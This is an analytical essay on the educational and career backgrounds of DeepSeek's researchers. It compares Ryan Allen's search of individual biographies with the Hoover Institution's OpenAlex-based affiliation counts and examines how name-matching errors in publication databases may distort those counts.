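# Where DeepSeek's Researchers Were Trained, and What That Shows About China's AI Talent

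## DeepSeek's author lists and the first checks of where its staff studied

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models that came close to the best American ones, and people in both countries began to ask who had built them and where those people had studied. Most of them studied at Chinese universities. A few hold doctorates from abroad, and many have too little information online for an outsider to tell where they studied. In the largest counts, the Hoover Institution found that over half of DeepSeek's authors had never held an affiliation outside China, but these counts are based on publication records rather than degrees.

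Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University, founded DeepSeek in July 2023. The money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started in 2015 that trades using machine learning. DeepSeek took no outside investment until May 2026, when it raised 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang, according to Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues noted in *DeepSeek* (2025) that even China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

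V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek released in December 2024, changed that. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue, Wang et al., 2024) reported performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, for a training run priced at $5.576 million. That figure assumes rented chips at $2 an hour and excludes earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a reasoning model built on V3 by rewarding it for correct final answers until it learned to work through problems at length. Times Higher Education reported in *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) that DeepSeek's app soon became the most downloaded in the United States and that the news shook financial markets. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, so better hardware was not an obvious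 explanation, and attention turned to the staff.

DeepSeek publishes no staff list, but its papers name many contributors. The V3 report groups them by role, with a long list under research and engineering, about thirty people under data annotation, and eighteen under business and compliance. An asterisk marks anyone who has since left. Liang appears in alphabetical order among the engineers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names 18 core contributors, describes what each did, and lists a much larger group of other contributors. Neither paper gives a university or former employer for anyone, and some authors' given names appear only as initials, as in Z.F. Wu. Tracing their backgrounds therefore requires other sources.

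### Degrees, affiliations and nationality

What one finds in other sources depends on whether one looks for degrees, affiliations, or nationality. A degree is a qualification from a university. An affiliation is the institution listed next to an author's name on a publication, which may be a university, an employer, or a lab where the author spent a few months. Nationality is citizenship, which cannot be established from a degree, an affiliation, or a Chinese name.

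"Educated in China", "never left China" and "works in China" are therefore three separate claims, and some people on DeepSeek's papers fit one but not another. Zijun Liu, who has left the company, did a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing but spent part of it as a visiting student at Stanford. Xingchao Liu took a first degree at Beihang University in Beijing and a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin before joining DeepSeek, and so came to work in China after studying in both countries. A student can also list an American company on a paper without leaving China, for example by interning at Microsoft Research Asia, which has offices there.

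Commentators have often gone from saying that DeepSeek's researchers were educated in China to saying that they never left. Brookings' 2026 commentary *Why China is winning in tech* describes a team "entirely educated in China" and, within three sentences, talent "that never left the country". Sun wrote in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* (February 2025) that none of Liang's team had studied overseas. This is wrong, because Xingchao Liu and Zizheng Pan, who are both listed on the V3 and R1 papers, studied abroad. Pan's doctorate is from Monash University in Australia. Even Stanford HAI's *Policy implications of DeepSeek AI talent base*, a summary of the 2025 count made with Hoover, states that more than half the researchers never left China "for schooling or work". That statement is based on affiliation data, which may not show a year abroad that produced no publication.

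### What Liang said about hiring

The idea of an all-Chinese team started with Liang. In July 2024, two months after DeepSeek released its V2 model and half a year before the company became famous, he gave an interview to a Chinese business outlet. It reached English readers through ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer said that many Chinese AI companies were obsessed with recruiting from overseas, and that the field's top 50 people might not work for Chinese companies. Liang replied that nobody on the V2 team had returned to China after studying or working abroad. "They are all local," he said. He acknowledged that the top 50 might be outside China, but said that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

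Liang described his staff as mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and young people a few years out of university. The hiring standard was "passion and curiosity". According to Chinese press coverage that Schneider and colleagues collected, DeepSeek looked for people born around 1998 with no more than five years of work experience. Other Chinese AI labs hired in much the same way.

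He seems to hold the same view now. In minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in late July 2026, he insisted that DeepSeek consists of "regular people" who work well together, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In Momentum Asia's translation of the transcript, which Liang has not confirmed, he tells investors that shortages of AI talent pass within two or three years because people can be trained quickly.

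Liang was in a position to know who worked for him, but he also had reasons to like the story, since a company that hires straight from Chinese campuses gains from a reputation for preferring their graduates. His July statement was about V2 and may have been accurate at the time, since Xingchao Liu and Pan appear on papers from December 2024. Later writers stretched it to cover everyone at the company. Marina Zhang, an academic at the University of Technology Sydney, was more careful when she told Times Higher Education that the founding team and core technical staff were "almost entirely" products of Chinese universities, but she gave no count.

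### Ryan Allen's search

Ryan Allen, who studies international higher education at Soka University of America, looked into where DeepSeek's researchers had studied. He first published the results name by name in his newsletter, College Towns, as *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, and then as a journal essay. Allen explained in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (2025) that the papers he started from listed over 200 names, too many to trace by hand. He narrowed the search to core contributors and people marked as having left, which gave him 31. He searched LinkedIn, GitHub, Google Scholar, personal websites and Twitter for each person's educational background.

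He found one for 22 of the 31. Two of the 22 had a degree from outside China, Pan from Monash and Xingchao Liu from Texas. His published list breaks down as follows, with Hong Kong counted as China.

| Group | People sampled | Education found | Degree from outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 core contributors | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| R1 contributors who had left | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Authors of DeepSeek-VL2, a model that handles images | 6 | 6 | 2 |
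| Further author of Janus-Pro, an image model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 22 | 2 |

Both people with foreign doctorates are among the six on the image-model paper. None of the 12 people he could trace on R1 had trained abroad. With numbers this low the difference may be chance, but the result depends on which DeepSeek paper one checks, and people usually check R1.

Thirteen of the 22 did their graduate work at Peking University or Tsinghua, the two most prestigious universities in China. Allen compares this to an American start-up full of people from Stanford and Harvard, which seems right. He lists a graduate degree but no undergraduate one for four of the 22, so his evidence doesn't quite support his statement that the R1 contributors he found studied in China from their undergraduate days onward. It would be surprising if any of the four had gone abroad for a first degree and returned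 for graduate school, though some people do.

Five of the 18 undergraduate degrees he found come from Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. These belong to a group of universities with ties to the Chinese military, and in 2020 the US government restricted their students from coming to American universities. For some of DeepSeek's younger staff, then, an American doctorate may never have been a realistic option, and a Chinese one says little about what they would have preferred. (The two people with foreign doctorates are both among these five.)

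Allen could not establish where nine of the 31 people in his sample studied. If none of the nine has a foreign degree, the share with one is 2 in 31, about 6%. If all nine do, it is 11 in 31, or 35%. The true share is very probably nearer the low end. Allen found links to Chinese universities for two of the nine, one to Beihang and one to the University of Science and Technology of China, but he rightly did not count an affiliation as a degree. People who studied in English-speaking countries may also be more likely to keep an English-language page that a searcher like Allen would find, though this is a guess. Even if all nine have foreign degrees, about two-thirds of his sample studied in China.

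Allen also chose prominent people and people who had left, and neither group necessarily resembles the other 170 or so people named on the papers. And he relied on what researchers post about themselves online, which can leave out a degree and can very easily leave out a semester abroad. He excluded Zijun Liu's time at Stanford from his tally because it led to no degree. That is correct for a count of degrees, but it means the tally cannot show how many of these people never left China.

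### The Hong Kong doctorate

One of the 12 R1 core contributors whom Allen traced, Junxiao Song, has a first degree from Zhejiang University and a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Allen's table of degrees marks foreign universities with an asterisk, but not the Hong Kong university. That choice is defensible, because Hong Kong is part of China. But Hong Kong runs its own university system and teaches largely in English, so someone asking whether mainland universities alone can produce frontier researchers would count Song separately. Counted that way, 11 of the 12 trained wholly on the mainland, as far as the records show, and 3 of the 22 in the full sample have a degree from outside the mainland.

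Song also had an important role. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, Song proposed GRPO, the algorithm at the centre of R1's training, wrote its first version, and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. In GRPO the model answers the same question many times (16 in R1's case), each answer gets a score, and training pushes the model towards answers that score above the group's average. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO doesn't, which saves a lot of computing. Two colleagues later refined the algorithm, and Allen traced both to Peking University.

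### The teachers, and The Economist's check

Allen had found that the team mostly studied in China, but he expected their professors to have trained in the West. A few of the biographies named an adviser or a senior researcher the person had worked with, which gave him a list of 13. Eight had no foreign degree. The other five had doctorates from Tokyo, Cornell, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the University of California, Irvine, and Stanford. His guess was mostly wrong, which he called the most surprising thing he found.

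This result is weaker than the one about the team, because it rests on 13 names that people happened to mention in a few biographies. Looking only at degrees again misses some training abroad. One of the eight had been a visiting student at the University of Pennsylvania, and another of the 13 did postdoctoral work in Canada after Tokyo. These people did learn their trade in China, but some of them learned it partly from an American company, Microsoft. Four of the 13 had worked for its research arm, three of them at Microsoft Research Asia. Daya Guo, the first name on the R1 paper, took a doctorate in a joint programme between that lab and Sun Yat-sen University.

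*China is winning the AI talent race* (The Economist, March 2026) makes the broadest claim about R1, that none of its core contributors held a degree from outside China. This agrees with Allen's finding but covers all 18 core contributors, of whom he could trace only 12. If the journalists traced the other six, they filled the largest gap in his evidence on R1. They explain how they traced conference-paper authors, using AI and manual searches, but not how they checked the R1 team, and they give no names. The claim also holds only if Song's doctorate counts as Chinese. It is best read as good support for Allen's finding on the core contributors, and it does not cover the rest of the R1 author list, which includes Pan and Xingchao Liu.

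## The Hoover Institution's counts of 2025 and 2026

Allen searched by hand and could establish the education of only 22 of DeepSeek's authors. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tried to cover every author by taking career histories from a database of publications. Amy Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and Emerson Johnston was then a master's student at Stanford. They published their count in April 2025 and updated it in June 2026.

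### How they built the career histories

Zegart and Johnston began with five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and January 2025. These describe the company's first language model (86 authors), V2 (156), a programming model called Coder-V2 (39), V3 (197) and R1 (about 200). The two online versions of the R1 paper list slightly different people, so Zegart and Johnston included anyone listed on either. After removing duplicates, they had 223 names.

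The pool of 223 includes the data annotators and business staff named on DeepSeek's papers, as well as researchers. Zegart and Johnston call all of them researchers, so when they write that over half of DeepSeek's researchers never left China, they mean over half of the people named on its papers.

In February 2025 they looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications with a profile for each author. They found profiles for 211 people. Ten of these listed no institution, which left 201 whose affiliations they could analyse. The ten had published only 4.4 works each on average and were probably junior staff.

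An OpenAlex profile is a set of publications that OpenAlex's software has attributed to one person. OpenAlex's *Authors Overview* explains that almost everything else on the profile comes from those publications. If a 2021 paper lists its author at Peking University, Peking University, China and 2021 go into that author's history. Nobody enters degrees, job titles or the dates of moves. OpenAlex's *Author object* defines a person's last known institution as the one on their most recent publication that lists an institution.

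Zegart and Johnston wrote scripts that collected each person's institutions, ordered them by year and noted their countries. The result is a sequence for each person, such as China → USA → China.

These sequences count only the years in which a researcher published. A student who spends five years on a doctorate in Texas and publishes in two of them is counted as having spent two years in the United States. The method can also overstate time abroad, because a single paper that lists an American lab counts as a year in the United States.

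### Where the 201 authors had been

Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever listed institutions in China, which is the 55% reported in headlines. The other 22 people in the pool of 223 had no usable record, but they can't change the 2025 result much. The share would be 60% if all of them had stayed in China and just under 50% if none had.

The other 90 authors, or 45%, had at least one affiliation outside China. Of these, 49 had listed an American institution at some point, and the other 41 had foreign affiliations only in other countries. This is far more foreign experience than Allen found, since only 2 of the 22 people he traced had a foreign degree. Part of the gap arises because affiliations cover more than degrees. Zegart and Johnston also seem to treat Hong Kong as separate from China, since one path they give is USA → China → Hong Kong → USA, whereas Allen counted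 it as Chinese. But some of the gap probably comes from OpenAlex profiles that mix up people with the same name.

Of the 201 researchers, 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation. Zegart and Johnston write that the other four appear never to have studied or worked in China. But all four co-wrote papers from DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, so it is more likely that OpenAlex didn't record DeepSeek as their institution. If OpenAlex often left DeepSeek out, the affiliation histories mostly show where people were before they joined the company.

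Zegart and Johnston found that 171 of the 201 authors were at Chinese institutions in 2025, 15 at American ones and 15 in other countries. But someone who left an American university for DeepSeek and has since published only DeepSeek papers could still be listed under the American university. Zegart and Johnston cite Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as examples of people who went to the United States and stayed, yet both are authors on all five DeepSeek papers. They may have left the company just before the count, but it seems more likely that they were in China all along and that the American figure of 15 is somewhat too high.

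Within China, the authors come from a wider range of institutions than Allen's list suggests. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, has ties to 53 of the 201 authors, mostly through the research institutes it runs across the country. Peking University has ties to 21 and Tsinghua to 16, so at most 37 authors, or 18%, have been at either. In Allen's sample, 13 of 22 did their graduate work at one of the two. He looked mainly at core contributors, so the two universities may well supply a larger share of DeepSeek's leading researchers than of its whole staff.

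### The 49 authors with American affiliations

Of the 49, 31 list an American institution in only one year, nine in two to four years, and nine in five or more. Zegart and Johnston, in their summary for Hoover, describe the 31 as having spent just one year in the United States before returning to China. The data show only that these people listed an American institution on papers from one year. Some may have made a short visit or none, and others may have spent several years there and published once.

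Zegart and Johnston sorted the 49 by the order of countries in their histories. The most common path, with 19 people, starts in China, goes abroad and ends in China. Another 11 people start in the United States and end in China. This doesn't make them American, since a Chinese student who first publishes during an American doctorate would look the same. Seven went from China to the United States and stayed. Six moved between the two countries more than once, and four of these were last recorded in America. (Liang Wenfeng is supposedly one of the six, which is hard to square with a career spent running a hedge fund and then DeepSeek in China.)

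They write in their summary that nearly 70% of the 49 now work in China. That comes to 34 people, the same number who have no current American affiliation. They take this as evidence that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then loses them. The sample can't show this, because it includes only people who wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou. A Chinese researcher who earned a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would not be in it. Most of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers who spent time in America will have gone back to China, however many other Chinese researchers stay.

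The 49 researchers are spread over 65 American institutions in 26 states, and no institution has more than three. Zegart and Johnston read this as broad contact with American research. However, the list includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell company, which are odd workplaces for people who build language models.

### The Key Team

Zegart and Johnston give special attention to the 31 people who are authors on all five papers, whom they call the Key Team. Despite the name, membership requires only authorship of every paper, not a leading role, and one member worked partly on data annotation. Coder-V2 has only 39 authors, so the Key Team is largely a list of people who worked on that model. It leaves out anyone central to V3 and R1 who did not work on Coder-V2, and anyone who joined after the first paper came out in January 2024.

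OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of the 31 Key Team members. Of those 28, 14 had been affiliated with an institution outside China, eight of them with an American one. That is 50%, compared with 45% of the whole pool, but in a group of 28 the difference amounts to one or two people. The researchers who had been at DeepSeek longest therefore seem to have had about as much recorded foreign experience as everyone else.

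The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors has a degree from outside China, but two of them, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao, are in the Key Team and have American affiliations, with Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan. These findings can both be true if the two men did some of their research as visitors to these universities while studying in China.

### Whether the team was experienced

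Press coverage in early 2025 described DeepSeek's staff as young and untested, much as Liang had. Zegart and Johnston use citation counts and the h-index to argue that the staff were more accomplished than that. The h-index is the largest number h such that a person has h publications with at least h citations each. Someone with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each, so one famous paper barely raises the index.

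For comparison they took the 265 authors of the system card for o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released before R1. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

| | DeepSeek, all authors | DeepSeek, Key Team | OpenAI o1 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median publications | 24 | 51 | 16 |
| Median citations | 249 | 501 | 338 |
| Mean citations | 1,059 | 1,554 | 4,403 |
| Median h-index | 7 | 10 | 6 |

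From these figures Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited than OpenAI's. But they compare a selected group of 31 at DeepSeek with everyone on OpenAI's list. Comparing all the authors at both companies gives a mixed result. The median DeepSeek author has more publications and an h-index one point higher, while the median OpenAI author has more citations, 338 against 249. OpenAI's mean citation count is four times DeepSeek's because a few OpenAI authors are extremely well known. On this evidence, typical authors at the two companies had similar records, though OpenAI had more very prominent researchers.

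In their summary they also describe the Key Team's average of over 1,500 citations as "debunking the narrative" of inexperienced talent. This goes too far, because the median is 501, and a recent graduate in a fast-moving part of AI can reach that with one or two popular papers. Citations also don't measure age or years of work, which is what Liang meant when he described hiring fresh graduates. Some of the Key Team's record comes from DeepSeek itself. Everyone in the group is an author on five DeepSeek papers, which could account for up to five points of an h-index of 10. The numbers do show that "untested" was wrong, since many of these people had already published research that others used, but they could still have been young.

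### The June 2026 update

The update adds two papers, on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026). The Hoover Institution says the update confirms the earlier findings and in most cases sharpens them.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 (90%) | 271 (76%) |
| China-only | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
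| Five or more years in the US | 9 | 13 |
| Key Team, China-only | 14 of 28 with data | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

The China-only share fell only slightly while the pool grew by more than half, which is the best evidence that the 2025 result was not peculiar to one set of papers. The share with an American affiliation rose from 24% to 30%. Neither change suggests that DeepSeek is relying less on people with foreign experience.

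Even these small changes are hard to interpret, because Zegart and Johnston changed the rule for who counts. The Hoover Institution says the pool grew "even with a stricter inclusion criterion", but its summary of the update does not define that criterion. Under a stricter rule, some people who counted in 2025 would no longer count in 2026. The 2026 totals include 70 more people with known affiliations than the 2025 totals, and 34 more in the China-only group. Both figures are net changes that combine new authors with any who dropped out, so they do not show that about half of DeepSeek's new authors had never left China. A proper comparison would require applying the 2026 rule to the first five papers.

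The new count also has a larger share of authors with no recorded affiliation, 85 of 356. The China-only share would be 65% if all 85 had stayed in China and 41% if none had. The true share is very probably above 50%, because people with no recorded affiliation tend to be junior and have had less time to go abroad. But the claim that the share is over half depends more on that assumption than it did in 2025.

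The database also changed between the counts. OpenAlex (2025) announced a complete rebuild that added 190 million works. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, from the German university library SUB Göttingen, describes user reports that fewer records listed an affiliation after the rebuild in November 2025. If the update drew on OpenAlex again, this could explain some of the missing data.

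The Key Team figures suggest that the records did change. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, and the team had 31 members in both years, so it must be the same 31 people. The number who were China-only fell from 14 in 2025 to 10 in 2026. At least four people therefore either gained a foreign affiliation in fourteen months, while still appearing on DeepSeek's papers, or had their records altered. Some may have published with foreign colleagues, but altered records seem the likelier cause for most. The team's citations also suggest altered records, since the Hoover Institution now puts the 2025 median at roughly 700, while the original report put it at 501.

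The median citation count for all authors rose from 249 to 681, and the Key Team's rose to 1,200. Zegart and Johnston attribute this partly to how often other researchers cited DeepSeek's work in 2025. Those citations probably explain most of the rise, since each of R1's roughly 200 authors gets credit for every citation of R1. The rise is good evidence of DeepSeek's influence, but weak evidence of how experienced its staff were when they joined.

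The update also reports that 70.3% of "internationally mobile contributors" ended up in China. This is close to the earlier figure of nearly 70%, but the earlier figure covered only people with American affiliations, and the new group may be wider. It must be a different group from both the 80 authors with American affiliations and the 126 with any foreign one, because no whole number of people out of 80 or 126 comes to 70.3%. Zegart and Johnston add that people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay. Only 13 had spent five or more years there, too few to rule out even a fairly large effect.

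## How far the publication records can be trusted

The Hoover counts depend on how accurately OpenAlex records who wrote each paper. OpenAlex makes many mistakes with Chinese names, and these probably make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The finding that over half of the authors have only Chinese affiliations therefore looks fairly safe, but several of the individual career histories in the 2025 report look unreliable.

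### How the software mixes people up

Name disambiguation means working out which papers by "Wei Wang" belong to which Wei Wang. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, its software compares names, co-authors, institutions, research topics and citations. It also uses ORCID, an identity number that researchers can register for and attach to their papers. Many papers carry no ORCID, so the software relies mostly on names, and OpenAlex acknowledges that it can still combine papers with two different ORCIDs into one profile.

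OpenAlex can merge two people into one profile or split one person's papers across several. Zegart and Johnston count people as China-only when every institution on their profile is Chinese, so merging lowers the China-only share and splitting raises it. If OpenAlex merges an engineer who never left China with a namesake in Ohio, the engineer's profile will list an American institution and include the namesake's citations. If it splits a researcher's profile, the papers from a stay abroad may end up in a profile that Zegart and Johnston did not check.

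Zegart and Johnston could also have picked the wrong person's profile. They don't explain how they chose among the many people a search for a common name brings up. Two of the authors they discuss appear only as B. Zhang and Y. Q. Wang, and both surnames are among the most common in China. They place B. Zhang at the University of Southern California on and off from 2007 to 2022, but we would need other evidence to show that this is the B. Zhang who worked on a DeepSeek paper.

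Chinese researchers are unusually hard to tell apart by name. The 100 most common surnames cover about 87% of the population, according to *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and most people have no middle name. International journals also print names in pinyin, the standard romanised spelling, so names written with different characters can all become "Wang Wei". In 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals, She, Yang and colleagues counted 81,177 different names in characters but only 68,601 after converting them to pinyin.

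### How often OpenAlex gets it wrong

The published accuracy tests cover other groups of researchers, and their results vary. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 people who had published at two leading AI conferences between 2003 and 2012. For 96 of them, the papers in their OpenAlex profile were certainly their own. That is a good result, but fewer Chinese researchers published at those conferences then than now. The same paper cites an earlier benchmark on which OpenAlex had an F1 score of about 0.82 out of 1. F1 combines the share of papers in a profile that belong there with the share of a person's papers that the profile includes.

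Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, looked for the OpenAlex profiles of 900 Chinese researchers who had published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023. They found that 87 (about 10%) had more than one profile and 72 had none. Among 900 Americans, 54 (6%) had more than one and 108 had none. They give no single figure for how often different people are merged into one profile, but say that precision is "not high" in any region and describe three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhiguo Zhang. They deliberately drew on people with several email addresses, which tilts the sample towards difficult names, so the rates for all Chinese researchers may be lower.

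Zhao and Chen also found the wrong publication year on 162 of the 463 papers they examined in detail. These errors don't affect the China-only share, but they can distort the sequences of countries in the Hoover report by making someone who started in China appear to have started in the United States.

In January 2026, OpenAlex called author matching "the hardest problem in bibliometrics" and promised to completely rewrite its system by the end of March (OpenAlex, 2026), but it missed that date. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that it had split about 3.2 million profiles that wrongly combined different people, but still had to fix cases where it had combined people with totally different names. Zegart and Johnston collected their first data in February 2025, about a year before this clean-up.

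Users were still reporting errors in author profiles a month before the Hoover update. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, described a profile that combined Miaosen Pang, an author of a paper on metal alloys, with a biomedical researcher. Another user replied that a team relying on author records was "right not to trust the data". These are complaints on a user forum, where people rarely post about correct profiles, so they don't show how common errors are.

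### Hoover's histories and Allen's biographies

Allen's name-by-name list in College Towns lets readers check some of the histories Zegart and Johnston describe. He found only Chinese degrees for 20 of the people he traced, but the Hoover report lists a foreign affiliation for at least eight of those 20. The table shows these eight and Liang Wenfeng, whose degrees Allen also gives.

| Person | Universities found by Allen | Foreign history given by Zegart and Johnston |
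|---|---|---|
| Zhihong Shao | Beihang, Tsinghua | University of Michigan |
| Qihao Zhu | Peking | Carnegie Mellon; Singapore |
| Daya Guo | Sun Yat-sen | Microsoft Research in Britain; Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State |
| Junxiao Song | Zhejiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | South Korea |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Peking | Started in the United States, then moved to China |
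| Zhiyu Wu | Peking | Several moves between China and the United States |
| Peiyi Wang | Tianjin, Peking | Boston College; stayed in the United States |
| Zhenda Xie | University of Science and Technology of China, Tsinghua | Eight years across UCLA and Optica |
| Liang Wenfeng | Zhejiang | Several moves between China and the United States |

Some of these affiliations could be real. Shao and Zhu, for instance, may have listed universities they visited as students. Guo's British affiliation may be an error, since he did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft Research Asia and OpenAlex could easily have matched "Microsoft Research" to the wrong laboratory.

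Other records are very hard to believe. Xie's shows eight years across UCLA and Optica, a scientific society for optics, which looks like the career of a physicist with the same name. Those years also leave little room for two degrees in China and a job at DeepSeek. Peiyi Wang's move to Boston College and Liang's periods in America probably belong to namesakes too, since they are hard to reconcile with the two researchers' work in China.

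Dejian Yang, another R1 core contributor, is a similar case. Allen found no degree for Yang, only a link to a laboratory at Beihang. The Hoover report has Yang moving from China to Britain to Australia, by way of Pharmaron, a company that does drug research for other firms, and not returning to China.

Comparing two published sources can't settle where any one of these people has been, because Allen's biographies may leave out visits. It also can't give an error rate, because Zegart and Johnston mostly name people whose histories include time abroad. Without a published list of their 111 China-only authors, readers can't count the cases where they and Allen agree. Zegart and Johnston do not seem to have discussed these cases in public, and nobody seems to have published a critique of their name matching.

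### Hospitals and Creative Commons

At least twelve of the 65 American institutions on the Hoover report's list are hospitals, drug companies or other medical organisations. A few AI researchers do work in medicine, but records that merge DeepSeek's researchers with medical researchers of the same name would explain most of these entries.

It is unlikely that anyone at DeepSeek worked for Creative Commons or ORCID, two other employers listed in the records. Creative Commons writes the copyright licences that appear on many free-to-read papers, and ORCID issues identity numbers to researchers. OpenAlex's software probably recorded a licence notice or an identity label as an employer.

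Besides merging errors, OpenAlex can make mistakes when it matches the address text on each paper to an institution. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* puts the precision of this step above 98% for most academic institutions, but says that the remaining errors across its whole catalogue run to millions and that precision is lower for companies and small institutes. Jeppsson (2026), in *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council) and example use of LLM*, found about 400,000 links between authors and Oldham Council, a local authority in northern England. Many came from papers whose authors had given no affiliation.

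The four authors with no recorded Chinese affiliation have links to Intel's British arm, the National University of Singapore, Purdue University and Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz. A graduate of Singapore or Purdue could well have joined DeepSeek without OpenAlex recording the move. For Y. Q. Wang, the author linked to Mainz, it is more likely that OpenAlex has used a different person's profile.

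### How much the errors could move the result

Suppose the true China-only share is *s*. Let *m* be the fraction of people with no foreign affiliation to whom the data wrongly give one, and *h* the fraction of people with a real foreign affiliation whom the data wrongly show as China-only. Then:

observed share = *s* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*) × *h*

The observed share in 2025 was 55%. The true share is about 65% if *m* is 20% and *h* is 10%, and about 50% if those values are swapped. It drops below half only if *h* is more than about ten percentage points higher than *m*.

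Nobody has measured either rate for DeepSeek's authors, but the comparison with Allen suggests *m* is substantial. If only four of the eight foreign histories in the table (excluding Liang) are false, *m* is at least a fifth in that group. Zhao and Chen's figure for splitting is about a tenth, and a split profile hides a foreign career only when the foreign papers are on the missing part. So the true share of authors who have never listed a foreign institution is probably higher than 55%, perhaps in the 60s.

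That reasoning doesn't apply to the claim that these people never left China. For that claim, *h* also includes every stay abroad that produced no paper, such as a coursework master's degree, so it could be much larger, and publication records can't show how large it is.

Merging also undermines Zegart and Johnston's conclusion that researchers who had been to America were among the most accomplished. They based it on the 2025 median for authors with American experience, which was 565 citations, against 249 for all authors. The Hoover Institution update repeats the point, with an average of 4,108 citations for the 80 people with American affiliations. But merging adds papers, institutions and citations to a profile together, so profiles that list an American institution would tend to have more citations even if many of the people had never been there. The nine authors with five or more recorded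 years in the United States average 4,541 citations, and Xie and B. Zhang are among them.

### Authors who are not researchers, and authors with no data

About a quarter of the people named on the V3 paper are listed as data annotators or business staff, not as researchers or engineers. Zegart and Johnston don't report a separate China-only share for the engineers and researchers, so it could be higher or lower than the overall share. Including support staff also makes it more likely that a name will be matched to the wrong person's publication record. If someone had never published before joining DeepSeek, a long publication record under that name is probably another person's.

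Zegart and Johnston write that nearly all of DeepSeek's researchers "were educated or trained in China", because 98% of authors with known affiliations have had a Chinese one. But all of them wrote papers for DeepSeek, which is in Hangzhou, so that figure should be close to 100% wherever they studied. Allen's evidence is much better, since all 18 of the undergraduate degrees he found came from Chinese universities.

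A month later, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) gave the same share as 89%. Zegart and Johnston probably divided the same 197 people by all 222 authors instead of the 201 with data. (The original report gives the total as 223 in most places and 222 in one chart.) Its list of the Key Team also marks Damai Dai as a core contributor to R1, though Dai is not among the 18, and leaves six real core contributors unmarked. None of these errors changes the main finding, but they suggest the checking was light.

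Missing data matter more, particularly in 2026, when they leave the China-only share anywhere between 41% and 65%. In 2025 the share would be above half if just one of the 22 people with missing data were China-only. In 2026, 34 of the 85 people with missing data (40%) would have to be China-only, which could easily be true of a group that is probably mostly junior. These bounds assume that every recorded history is correct, so the merging and splitting errors could move the true share outside them.

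## Whether the finding shows that China's AI talent is self-sufficient

Even allowing for errors in the records, most of DeepSeek's authors have probably never listed an institution outside China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce frontier AI researchers on its own, and that the United States fails to keep the Chinese researchers it trains. The first conclusion is largely right if it means that Chinese universities can staff a leading lab, though such labs still rely on foreign research and chips. The conclusion about the United States doesn't follow from a list of DeepSeek's authors, and a study that tracked Chinese researchers in America found that most of them stayed.

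### Independence and retention

In their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston describe two problems for the United States. American institutions train researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers "who never pass through the United States at all". Zegart seems to worry more about the second problem. In a 2025 Hoover Institution podcast, she called it the most disconcerting thing they had found. She compared the supply of researchers to a supply chain in which China can increasingly grow its own, while America depends on people from abroad and is therefore "asymmetrically vulnerable".

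America does depend on foreign students. Students on temporary visas earned 59% of US doctorates in computer science in 2021, according to Brookings. Zegart and Johnston argue that export controls and spending on computing can't fix this on their own, because researchers carry their knowledge, "the ultimate portable weapon", in their heads.

In 2025 Zegart and Johnston proposed that the United States compete much harder to attract and keep foreign researchers, and that it improve science and maths teaching in schools. In the podcast Zegart also argued for federal support for basic research, a national computing infrastructure for universities and closer partnerships with allies. A new visa rule can change who arrives next year, but better maths lessons for ten-year-olds won't produce an AI researcher for more than a decade. *The 2026 US Talent Report*, which Zegart and Johnston published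 in September 2026, warns that America's advantages over China are narrowing rapidly.

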